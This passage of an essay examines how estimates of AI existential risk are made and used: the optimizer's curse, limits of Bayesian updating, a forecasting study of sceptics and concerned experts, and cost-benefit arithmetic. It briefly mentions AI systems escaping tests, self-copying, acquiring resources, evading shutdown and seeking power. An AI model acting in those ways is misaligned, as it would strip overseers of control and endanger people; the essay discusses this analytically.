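Charity evaluators sometimes make this kind of correction. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on their cost-effectiveness, divided its estimate for treating intestinal worms by about eight, partly because the estimate relied heavily on one randomised trial. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) asks how large the correction should be for an estimate based on no trials, and reports finding no one who similarly adjusts estimates of extinction risk. The forum writer who cut his p(doom) from 42.22% to 17.42% did make such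 an adjustment, but only by a factor of 2.4.

Nobody knows the right factor for AI. In the example, the official knew how often the expert was wrong and that ten of the 1,000 technologies were dangerous. If 100 had been dangerous, he should have read "10%" as about 3%. Discounting requires assuming, before looking at the evidence, how common real dangers are, and people who disagree about p(doom) usually disagree about that too.

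### A model of the optimizer's curse

People usually hear about a risk because somebody has judged it to be unusually large, so the estimate they hear is more likely to be too high. The top item in a ranking of noisy estimates has probably been overestimated, a tendency known as the optimizer's curse. In titotal's simplest example, threat A has a 0.25% chance of causing extinction and threat B has a 1% chance. An analyst estimates A at 2% and B at 1.1%, so A wrongly ranks first, with an estimate eight times too high.

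In June 2026, titotal built a computer model to see how large the effect might be for existential risks. Each run had four steps:

- The model generated 100 threats, each with a true chance of causing extinction of at least 1 in 10 million. Larger risks were rarer, so that threats ten times as probable were ten times less common.
- It multiplied each true probability by a random error. About 68% of the estimates were within a factor of 100 of the truth, and they were as likely to be too low as too high. Any estimate above 100% became 100%.
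- It ranked the threats by their estimated probabilities.
- It compared the top threat's estimated probability with its true one.

In one run, the top threat seemed to have a 6.64% chance of causing extinction, but its true chance was 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Over several thousand runs, the estimated probability for the top threat was too high by a median factor of about 60,000.

A rough calculation explains this surprising result. The true probabilities in the model mostly lie within a factor of about ten of each other, while the errors are typically a factor of 100 in either direction. The ranking therefore depends mainly on the errors. The top threat is almost a random pick as far as its true probability is concerned, but its error is usually close to the largest upward error on the list. The largest of 100 values drawn from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above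 the average. One standard deviation here is two orders of magnitude, so the largest error is about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. The median is a little lower because the true probabilities also have some influence on which threat comes top.

titotal then changed the assumptions one at a time. With ten threats, the overestimate was about 1,000 times, and with 1,000 threats it was about a million. Each extra order of magnitude of typical error made it roughly 100 times larger. Making true risks more unequal reduced it, but not dramatically, unless titotal went well beyond the range usually seen in nature. Even when the analysts underestimated every threat by an average factor of 1,000, the top one still came out at least ten times too high.

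Changing several assumptions at once could remove the curse. With only ten threats, very unequal risks, smaller errors and a strong bias towards optimism, the top threat was underestimated. With the opposite combination, it was overestimated by a factor of a trillion. Because a probability cannot exceed one, that could happen only if the true probability were below one in a trillion, so the model can produce cases very unlike any an official would recognise.

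In another version, half the threats were "grounded", with typical errors of a factor of ten, and half were "speculative", with typical errors of a factor of 100. The true risks were distributed the same way in both groups. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was really four times as dangerous. titotal compares this with Ord's estimate that the existential risk from AI is 100 times that from nuclear war. If Ord thought his AI estimate was much less certain than his nuclear one, he could consistently conclude that nuclear war was the greater danger, though titotal doesn't claim that he should.

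### Whether the assumptions hold

The model itself applies ordinary arithmetic to made-up numbers, as Alexander recommends. titotal disagrees with that advice and sees the irony, but says that anyone who distrusts the model for this reason should also distrust estimates of extinction risk. Nobody can check the model against known extinction risks, but titotal suggests asking a research group to rank threats whose true probabilities are known, then measuring how much the group overestimates the top one.

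In the discussion of *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the commenter dan.pandori said that the choice of parameters fully explained the result, because the true risks covered only about two orders of magnitude while the errors covered eight. In reply, titotal made the risks more unequal and the errors smaller. In one run, the most dangerous threat was 10 million times as dangerous as the least. The median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

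The reply supports the curse but not the headline claim. If an estimate of 10% is 60,000 times too high, the true risk is about 1 in 600,000, and few governments would spend much to reduce it. If the estimate is 100 times too high, the true risk is 1 in 1,000, which is alarming when the outcome is the death of everyone on Earth.

titotal also considers the assumption about true risks the weakest part of the model. Earthquakes, wars, wildfires and many other dangers follow a similar pattern, with larger events becoming steadily rarer. But those patterns compare small earthquakes with large ones, and the model compares different kinds of danger, such as asteroids and AI. With titotal's settings, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true risk above 1%. titotal chose the scale so that the top estimates would come out at a few per cent, like real ones.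 If errors really are that large, this makes sense, but somebody who starts out thinking that a 1% risk is quite plausible will reject the model before any threat has been ranked.

The size of the errors matters even more. titotal based it on how widely experts disagree in surveys, but disagreement isn't the same as error. The middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave answers between 0.25% and 12%. If the answers followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this range would imply a standard deviation of about 1.25 orders of magnitude, not two. With errors of that spread, the largest of 100 would typically be a factor of about 1,300. The very low answers in the surveys make the overall spread much wider, but they don't show that anyone's estimate is 100 times too high.

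Policymakers also tend to hear a group's median rather than one person's guess. dan.pandori pointed out that averaging removes some of the noise. If 100 people made independent errors of two orders of magnitude, their average on a logarithmic scale would typically be wrong by only 0.2 orders of magnitude, and the largest error among 100 such averages would be a factor of about three. But if the people in each group also shared an error of typically one order of magnitude, the largest would be a factor of about 350. titotal suspects that people worried about AI share many mistakes because they read and recruit each other. If so, their errors could be larger or smaller than their disagreement suggests.

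The model also assumes that errors about different threats are unrelated. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too. An analyst who exaggerates every threat by the same factor will still rank them correctly. If half the variance of the errors came from such general optimism or pessimism, the errors that affect the ranking would have a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude, and the largest of 100 would be a factor of about 3,000 instead of 100,000. titotal left correlations out and expects that including them would make the curse smaller.

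A commenter, Jack_S, doubted that AI reached the top of the list by chance. In the model, a new set of errors usually puts a different item at the top, but in reality AI, nuclear war and pandemics repeatedly rank highest. Jack_S thinks several people identified the danger from AI independently, often long before anyone ranked or quantified it, and that evidence about AI systems has since strengthened their case. The model doesn't include analysts learning from evidence.

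titotal answers that the rankings aren't independent. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned of AI in the early 2000s, his ideas spread through the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and those communities came to dominate research on existential risk. An early overestimate could have spread with them. People who have never ranked anything may still inherit the error, because interviewers ask them about AI and not supervolcanoes for the same reason. This history is plausible, but it is a separate claim that the model can't support. To test it, one would have to find out whether people like Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton became worried because of those communities or because of what they saw in their own research.

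Even if titotal is right about the curse, the threat that ranks first need not change. MaxReith, another commenter, pointed out that when all the estimates are equally uncertain, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice, although its risk is probably much smaller than it looks. The order can change only when some estimates are more uncertain than others, as in the version with grounded and speculative threats. A badly inflated estimate for AI could therefore still lead a government to study the right danger. Jack_S added that research is especially valuable when a risk looks large and is very uncertain, because it could change what many people do. The same estimate would be a much worse guide to how much economic growth to give up for a pause in AI development, since that depends on the size of the risk and not just its rank.

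## Whether updating on evidence rescues a poor prior

An official who discounts a rough estimate has to assume something about the risk before she looks at the evidence. Defenders of p(doom) reply that this assumption, her prior, matters less than it seems because she can correct it as she learns more. If she starts too high or too low, updating on the evidence by Bayes' rule should move her towards the truth.

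This does work for some questions, and mathematicians have proved theorems that explain why.

### A coin of unknown bias

titotal gives a standard example. A friend has a coin that may favour heads or tails by any amount. He tosses it three times and gets three heads. How likely is a fourth?

Call the coin's bias *b*, the share of heads it would produce in the long run. Before the first toss, titotal treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A coin with bias *b* has a *b*³ chance of landing heads three times in a row. That is 72.9% for a bias of 0.9 and 2.7% for a bias of 0.3, so after three heads the higher bias is 27 times as likely as the lower one. Giving every possible bias its new weight and then taking the average produces

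(∫ *b* × *b*³ d*b*) / (∫ *b*³ d*b*) = (1/5) / (1/4) = 80%

with *b* running from 0 to 1. In general, after *h* heads in *n* tosses the chance of another head is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Now add an observer who is fairly sure that the coin is fair. His prior counts for as much as 100 earlier tosses, half of them heads, so his estimate is (*h* + 50)/(*n* + 100). If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, a typical run might look like this after the first three tosses:

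| Tosses | Heads | Uniform prior | Expects a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 80% | 51% |
| 100 | 70 | 69.6% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 70.0% | 68.2% |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 70.0% | 69.8% |

By the last row, it hardly matters where either of them started.

In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a person who updates on an endless stream of observations should be certain that her credences will settle on the truth, as long as the rival hypotheses predict different observations. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that two people who update on the same growing body of evidence should expect their predictions to converge, provided that neither rules out anything the other considers possible.

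For a dispute like the one about the coin, convergence needs three things:

- **No possibility ruled out at the start.** A credence of zero stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. This condition is stricter than it sounds. If one person is certain that the coin lands heads exactly 50% of the time, and another is certain that it's 60%, no number of tosses will bring them together.
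- **Agreement on what the evidence means.** Both observers accept that a coin with a bias of 0.9 produces three heads in a row 72.9% of the time.
- **Plenty of data.** The theorems describe what happens in the long run and don't say how long that is.

Doob's theorem also gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to. Under the theorem, a person should be certain, by the standards of her own prior, that she will reach the truth. If her prior excluded the truth, she will be just as certain of reaching it, but mistaken.

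### Too little data

Few people rule out an AI catastrophe completely, although some participants in the 2022 tournament answered exactly zero. A credence of one in a billion can recover in principle, but raising it to about 50% would take nine successive pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. And nobody can give the right credence to a danger that no one has thought of yet.

The shortage of data is a bigger problem. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried person puts it at 25%. Both then see evidence that they agree is ten times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%, and the worried person's rise from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. The table shows how more evidence of the same strength would change their estimates.

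| Pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 1 | 1% | 77% |
| 2 | 9% | 97% |
| 3 | 50% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 91% | 99.97% |

Their odds differ by a factor of 333 in every row, because each piece of evidence multiplies both by the same amount. But the first piece widens the gap between their probabilities from 25 to 76 percentage points, and they don't reach similar conclusions until the fourth.

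A likelihood ratio of 10 is also a demanding requirement. The event would need, say, a 50% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. The four pieces of evidence must be independent too.

Reassuring evidence of the same strength would work faster in this example, since two pieces would take the worried person from 25% to 0.3%. But it is hard to think of an event that reassuring. Survival alone would be weaker evidence. If she spreads her 25% evenly over 75 years, ten years without a catastrophe lower her estimate only to about 22%.

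Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that hardly any evidence can change people's beliefs about extinction by AI, unlike their beliefs about asteroid risk. They therefore suspect that forecasts mostly reflect the priors people had when they joined the forecasting community. On that view, updating can't correct a bad prior because there is little evidence to update on.

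### One incident, two readings

More data would help only if people agreed on what it meant. Suppose two officials both start with a 10% estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, and then an AI system escapes from a test and attacks a company before engineers shut it down.

The first official sees the incident as a sign of danger. She thinks it had a 60% chance of happening if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her likelihood ratio is 3, so her estimate rises to 25%. Her colleague thinks that small disasters frighten companies into adding safeguards, and that a real catastrophe would probably come without warning. He gives the incident a 20% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. His likelihood ratio is one half, so his estimate falls to about 5%.

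They began with the same prior, saw the same event and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but their estimates moved in opposite directions. If they treat later incidents the same way, more data will widen the gap. After five incidents, her estimate would be 96% and his would be 0.3%.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk from Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The two officials agree on the facts of the incident but disagree about a causal premise, that catching one failure makes the next less likely. They could look for evidence by studying what companies did after earlier failures, but they would then need to agree on how closely those failures resemble the ones that could kill everyone.

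### The sceptics and the concerned

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to learn why people with such different estimates don't converge. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The institute expected the concerned participants to put it above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study.

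Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group had written them, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

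The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave as a reason that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, which had little to do with the debate.

The earlier tournament had ended in the same stalemate. Karger and colleagues call this "puzzling" if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little fear of soon being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which fits this explanation. A more charitable explanation is that participants had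 already heard their opponents' arguments, so hearing them again gave them no new evidence and no reason to change their forecasts.

### What would change their minds

The institute also asked which events might bring the groups closer to agreement. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas, almost all about what might happen by 2030. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four others. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would estimate the risk of catastrophe to be if it happened.

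The most promising question was whether METR, or another organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Even its answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants.

Rosenberg and colleagues explain the figure using a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. The concerned participant would move to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and to 19.4% if it didn't. The sceptic would stay at about 0.2% in both cases. A positive finding would therefore widen the gap between them to about 30 percentage points. The gap shrinks by about one point on average only because they both expect METR not to find them, a result that would reassure the concerned participant slightly.

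The two groups' medians show how little they agreed about what the finding would mean. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. The concerned group's median would be 25% with the finding and about 23% without it, so their likelihood ratio was barely above 1. Some of them thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, others thought it would mean that testers were good enough to catch the danger in time, and one wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out."

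In another question, participants imagined two separate events in which AI killed people, the second on a larger scale than the first. Such events would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1.3%. The concerned group's median was lower if the events happened (17%) than if they didn't (23%), presumably because some expected the deaths to force governments to act. But in a quick version of the question, the concerned group had given 37% if the events happened. Either an hour's thought or a change in the wording had been enough to make the group treat the events as a reason to lower their estimate slightly instead of raising it sharply.

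For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people they trusted would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1% if superforecasters as a group reached 5%. The median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6% if three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates. Updating this way is reasonable if the trusted people would change their minds only for good reasons. But if they are also waiting for each other, the evidence may take a long time to have any effect.

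The 5% figure is for a single question. The institute didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together, which could close much more of the gap. With 22 participants, small differences between questions don't mean much.

The groups also agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

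### Evidence since 2023

AI achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, ten years earlier than superforecasters had predicted in the 2022 tournament and five years earlier than experts had. The sceptics' answers in the study suggest that this would not have shaken them. Their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't. Both sides already expected very capable AI this century, so its early arrival is relevant to only part of their disagreement.

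The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is closer to the METR question because it involved AI agents acting outside their makers' control. But it didn't show all the abilities in the question, which included evading shutdown. People also disagreed about what it meant, and since Kapoor and Narayanan don't give a p(doom), nobody can work out how far it moved their views.

The rise in AI Impacts' survey median between 2023 and December 2024 is the best sign that researchers have become more worried, although the respondents weren't all the same people. The median at the February 2026 summit was 25%, the same as the concerned group's starting figure in 2023, but the two questions were too different to show that worried people haven't changed their estimates. Measuring who has updated would require asking the same 22 people the same questions again.

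### Updating with guessed inputs

titotal has a more basic complaint about how people use Bayes' rule. In the breast cancer example, researchers have measured every input. On most other subjects people guess, a habit that titotal calls "pop-Bayes". Someone might start with a 1% chance that aliens exist, guess that the number of UFO reports is ten times as likely if they do, and conclude that the chance is about 9%.

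The arithmetic is right, but the result depends as much on the guessed likelihood ratio as on the guessed prior. If people would report strange lights in the sky equally often without any aliens, the true ratio is 1, so the estimate should have stayed at 1% and the update has made it nine times too high. titotal accepts that people who update informally can forecast political events very well, as Tetlock's research found, but those forecasters learn from regular feedback on their mistakes.

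Reducing a belief to one number also discards information needed for the next update, as with the two coins that each had a 50% chance of heads. titotal therefore recommends tracking the whole range of possibilities and how likely each is.

For AI, titotal imagines a woman called Harriet who divides her credence between three views:

- Superintelligence is coming and will almost certainly kill everyone (5%).
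- AI will be powerful and sometimes misused, but early accidents will probably lead to safeguards, leaving a 1% chance of catastrophe (70%).
- AI is mostly hype, and the chance of catastrophe is about one in a trillion (25%).

Harriet's overall p(doom) is 5% × 100% + 70% × 1%, or 5.7%, since the third view adds almost nothing. If she reads that laboratories that store dangerous viruses have poor security, and doubles the risk on the middle view, her total rises only to 6.4%. If she instead learns something that is ten times less likely on the first view than on the other two, her total falls to about 1.3%. Someone who knew only her original total couldn't have predicted either change.

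This is a much better way to update, and it shows Harriet which evidence to look for. But she still had to guess the 5% probability she gave the first view, and most of her p(doom) comes from that guess.

### The humble cosmologist

titotal then takes the method to an extreme. A journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a computer simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down, killing everyone. He says he has no idea. The journalist insists that he quantify his uncertainty, so he spreads his credence evenly over 100 orders of magnitude. He gives a 1% chance that the true probability is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, a 1% chance that it is between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%.

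A few days later the cosmologist reads in the newspaper that he has predicted a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown. The journalist got this figure by averaging over the cosmologist's whole range. The average probability within the top slice is about 39%, so that slice contributes 1% × 39%, or 0.39%. The next slice contributes a tenth as much, the one below it a hundredth, and the total is 0.43%, or 1 in 230. The cosmologist protests that his median was 10⁻⁵⁰. The journalist answers that the cosmologist gave a 1% chance to a world in which shutdown is a serious danger, and the overall risk can't be much smaller than that.

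The journalist uses the same method that gave 80% for the coin. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a range of possible probabilities always reduces to its average, so anyone who accepts the cosmologist's range should accept 1 in 230. titotal still suspects a mistake, because the method seems to favour dangers that nobody can disprove. The chance of a collision this century with an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs is roughly one in a million, so on these numbers a threat with no hard evidence behind it is over 4,000 times as likely as one that scientists have studied for decades.

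titotal's test is a machine that would remove the risk of shutdown for good but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. If the cosmologist believes his 1 in 230, he should switch it on, since it would cut the danger by more than three-quarters. titotal wouldn't. One could take that refusal as a reason not to rely on expected values, but a simpler explanation is that nobody in the cosmologist's position really gives a 1% chance to the top slice. He wrote it down because he had to put something there.

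A commenter on titotal's argument took this line and blamed the prior. The cosmologist's answer depends heavily on where he chose to end his range. If he had stopped at 10⁻¹⁰, with a 10% chance for each slice, the same calculation would have given 1 in 23, and if he had continued to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it would have given about 1 in 2,300. He has no reason to choose one stopping point over another, so the range can't represent pure ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, a standard prior for an unknown probability, gives an average of 50%, which the cosmologist would presumably find even less plausible.

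The commenter thinks the cosmologist knows too much to use any of these. Most strange claims about the universe are false, including the claim that it rides on a giant turtle, so he should start very close to zero. He has also heard a specific argument that we live in a simulation, which should raise his estimate. It is hard to say by how much, because an argument doesn't come with a likelihood ratio as a coin toss does.

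This is a good diagnosis, but it doesn't support the claim that priors hardly matter. If the cosmologist's mistake was choosing a bad prior, evidence ought to correct it. Suppose his numbers are for shutdown in any one century. After one uneventful century, his estimate for the next would fall to about 1 in 460. After nine, it would be about 1 in 2,300, which is still above the one-in-a-million chance of a huge asteroid collision.

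There is more evidence about AI than about the simulation, but much of the case for a catastrophe also consists of arguments, and people weigh those very differently. In the 2023 study, the concerned group was more willing to rely on theories with several logical steps, while the sceptics wanted real examples of dangerous behaviour.

### Means and medians of uncertain probabilities

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates's entry for an essay contest, examines the gap between the average and the typical case in estimates of AI catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps to catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's model, assuming that someone builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

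Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by picking one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, which Bates presents as the best estimate of the risk.

The typical result is low because one low answer makes the product low, and no high answer can offset it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step that is certain leaves the result unchanged. Bates borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to explain why we see no aliens. They argued that even if the average number of civilisations is high, there may be a good chance that there are none.

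Bates's results support the claim that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, if the 42 people's answers are a fair guide to the possibilities. The results don't support 1.6% as the chance of catastrophe. If there were 1,000 planets like ours, half with a 40% risk and half with a 0.1% risk, the geometric mean of the two risks would be 2%, but about 200 planets, or 20%, would be lost. An inhabitant who didn't know which kind of planet she lived on should put her chance of catastrophe at 20%.

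The same is true of the average in Bates's model. Because the computer picked each answer independently, the simple mean of the artificial forecasts should be about 18.7%, the figure Bates started with. Bates acknowledges that the simple mean stays close to the usual estimates. The true average of people's views may be higher, since people who are pessimistic about one step are likely to be pessimistic about others, and mixing different people's answers hides this. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

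The spread does matter for deciding what to investigate. If half the possible worlds are fairly safe and a few are extremely dangerous, learning which kind we live in is very valuable. Bates thinks the most useful question to investigate is whether people could contain an AI system that had begun to seek power. Good evidence on that question would change the estimate far more than another survey would.

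### Changes of mind that one can foresee

Carlsmith, whose step-by-step estimate rose from 5% to about 10%, argues that people who put off worrying because they trust evidence to correct their estimates should make part of the correction now. He noticed that many people became much more worried about AI when they tried GPT-4, although they could have predicted that AI would improve. He had reacted similarly himself, accepting the arguments for years without feeling afraid because the danger seemed abstract until he could see more capable systems.

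The rules of probability require a person's credence today to equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the next generation of AI will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If she says 15% and plans to raise it when the new system arrives, she is ignoring her own belief that the system will probably be frighteningly capable.

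It follows that nobody should think their credence more than 50% likely to ever double, or more than 10% likely to ever rise tenfold. A sceptic at 0.1%, for example, should see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. Hickman's sceptic broke this rule by giving a 1% chance to a cyberattack that would multiply his estimate by a thousand, when the limit was 0.1%.

Carlsmith accepts that people can sometimes predict which way their estimates will move. The woman at 42% has an 80% chance of going up by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of going down by 32, so her expected change is zero. Someone who thinks that AGI is likely but only slightly dangerous can also expect to become a little more worried when it arrives, then less worried as the years pass safely. But a person who thinks doom is unlikely should generally expect to relax as evidence comes in. If she keeps becoming more alarmed,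 she should suspect that her earlier estimates were too low.

The rule also limits how often an estimate should swing. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that someone at 20% can have at most a two-in-three chance of reaching 30%, and someone at 30% at most a seven-in-eight chance of returning to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips is therefore below 0.5%. A person whose p(doom) swings with each week's headlines is probably reacting to something other than evidence.

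The rule doesn't help anyone choose a starting estimate, since people who start at 0.1% and 25% can both follow it perfectly. It also applies only to changes of mind that a person would consider justified. An official may correctly predict that next year's newspapers will frighten her, but if she thinks they will exaggerate, she has no reason to raise her estimate today.

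## From a probability to a policy decision

An official who has settled on a probability of catastrophe still has to decide what to do about it. Governments often use cost-benefit analysis, in which they estimate what a policy would cost and what it would save, and adopt it if the savings are larger. The savings from a policy against a possible disaster are an expected value, so they depend on how likely the disaster is.

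### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the policy, *V* the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy, *f* the share of the risk that the policy removes, and *C* its cost. The policy lowers the probability by *p* × *f*, so its expected benefit is *p* × *f* × *V*. It is worth adopting if this is more than *C*, which happens when *p* is above

break-even probability = *C* / (*V* × *f*)

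The official can use this formula without knowing p(doom) exactly, as long as she knows whether it is above or below the break-even probability.

American agencies value lives by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation currently uses that figure as the value of a statistical life in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026).

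The rest of this example is illustrative arithmetic, not an official estimate. For 340 million Americans, *V* is about $4.8 quadrillion. Suppose a policy has a one-time cost of $100 billion and removes 1% of the risk, so that a 10% risk would become 9.9%. Its break-even probability is $100 billion / ($4.8 quadrillion × 0.01), or about 0.21%. A policy that costs $1 trillion and removes the same share of the risk breaks even at about 2.1%.

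The table compares policies that each remove 1% of the risk with some estimates of the chance of extinction by AI by 2100.

| Estimate | $10 billion (breaks even at 0.02%) | $100 billion (0.21%) | $1 trillion (2.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates answering "1 in X": 1 in 30 million | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| AI experts, lower quartile: 0.25% | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
| Median superforecaster: 0.38% | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
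| Median AI expert: 3% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |

The disagreement between the median superforecaster and the median AI expert matters only for the trillion-dollar policy, and both could support the cheaper ones.

The $100 billion policy passes only narrowly at the superforecaster's probability, though, and other reasonable values of *V* would change the result. If the catastrophe would come in 2080 and officials discount future lives by 2% a year, each life counts about a third as much today, and the break-even probability rises to 0.6%. If they don't discount future lives but count all 8.3 billion people at the American value, the break-even probability falls to less than 0.01%.

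Extinction also may not be exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares the official value of a life with the value implied by US spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that the country spent at most $3 billion to reduce the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. This implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life. At that value, the $100 billion policy would break even at 3.9%, above the median AI expert's estimate.

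Low spending on asteroid defence shows that governments don't automatically spend what the official value of a life would justify. It doesn't prove that Americans care less about extinction than about car crashes. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority, and she suggests the public may have trouble judging small probabilities.

### How much of the risk a policy removes

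The 1% figure for the share of risk removed was also made up. Since the formula multiplies *f* by *p*, a tenfold error in the policy's effect matters as much as a tenfold error in the risk. The $100 billion policy breaks even at a catastrophe probability of 2.1% if it removes 0.1% of the risk, and at 0.02% if it removes 10%.

NASA measured part of the answer for asteroids in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into a harmless one and seeing how far its path moved. Nobody can run such a test for an AI catastrophe. To estimate what an inspection law would achieve, an official would have to guess which failures could lead to extinction, how many of them inspectors would catch, and what companies would do in response. Suppose half the risk comes from failures that inspectors could see, inspectors would catch one in five of those, and the law covers half of the relevant companies. The law would then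 remove 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%, of the risk. Doubling each guess would give 40%, and halving each would give 0.6%.

The response of other countries is especially hard to predict. Chevalier expects some of them to benefit from American safety research without paying for any. She also thinks that if the United States restricts its own AI companies, other countries might take more risks to get ahead. If that effect were large enough, the restrictions would increase total risk, and a higher p(doom) would be a reason to reject them.

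For the same reason, the most worried person shouldn't always want to spend the most. Someone might put the risk at 90% but think a research programme would remove only a thousandth of it, because she considers the problem nearly hopeless. She expects the programme to lower the risk by 0.09 percentage points. Her colleague puts the risk at 2% and thinks the programme would remove a tenth of it, or 0.2 percentage points, so he should be willing to pay more than twice as much for it.

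### The baseline problem

Many published estimates can't be used in the formula because *p* is the risk without the policy, and a p(doom) usually already accounts for expected safety work.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the risk would be 20% if nobody worked on safety, but expects safety work to reduce it to 4%. Her p(doom) is therefore 4%. A finance minister deciding whether to abolish the work sees that figure and concludes that the work can't reduce the risk by more than four percentage points, when the forecaster actually expects it to reduce the risk by 16. If she expected the work to be even more successful, her p(doom) would be lower and the work would appear less useful to the minister.

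A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes the same mistake for asteroids. If we were sure of deflecting any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero. Someone might then decide that we didn't need to prepare, and the probability would go back up.

If the minister wanted to add a new programme to the existing work, her 4% would be a suitable starting point, provided she hadn't already assumed he would add it. He would also need to know what the programme could achieve once others had taken the easiest precautions. He can't learn any of this from a survey that reports only a median p(doom), because he needs separate estimates with and without the programme.

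Even those would be hard to make. Lashkari points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies develop AI. The cost of a safety policy therefore includes any delay to useful products, and its benefit depends on what companies would have built otherwise.

### How much economists would spend

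Some economists have done these calculations in full. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

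His model has a single risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. In the main case, he assumes that:

- the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety;
- unlimited spending could remove half of it;
- spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part;
- future generations count for nothing.

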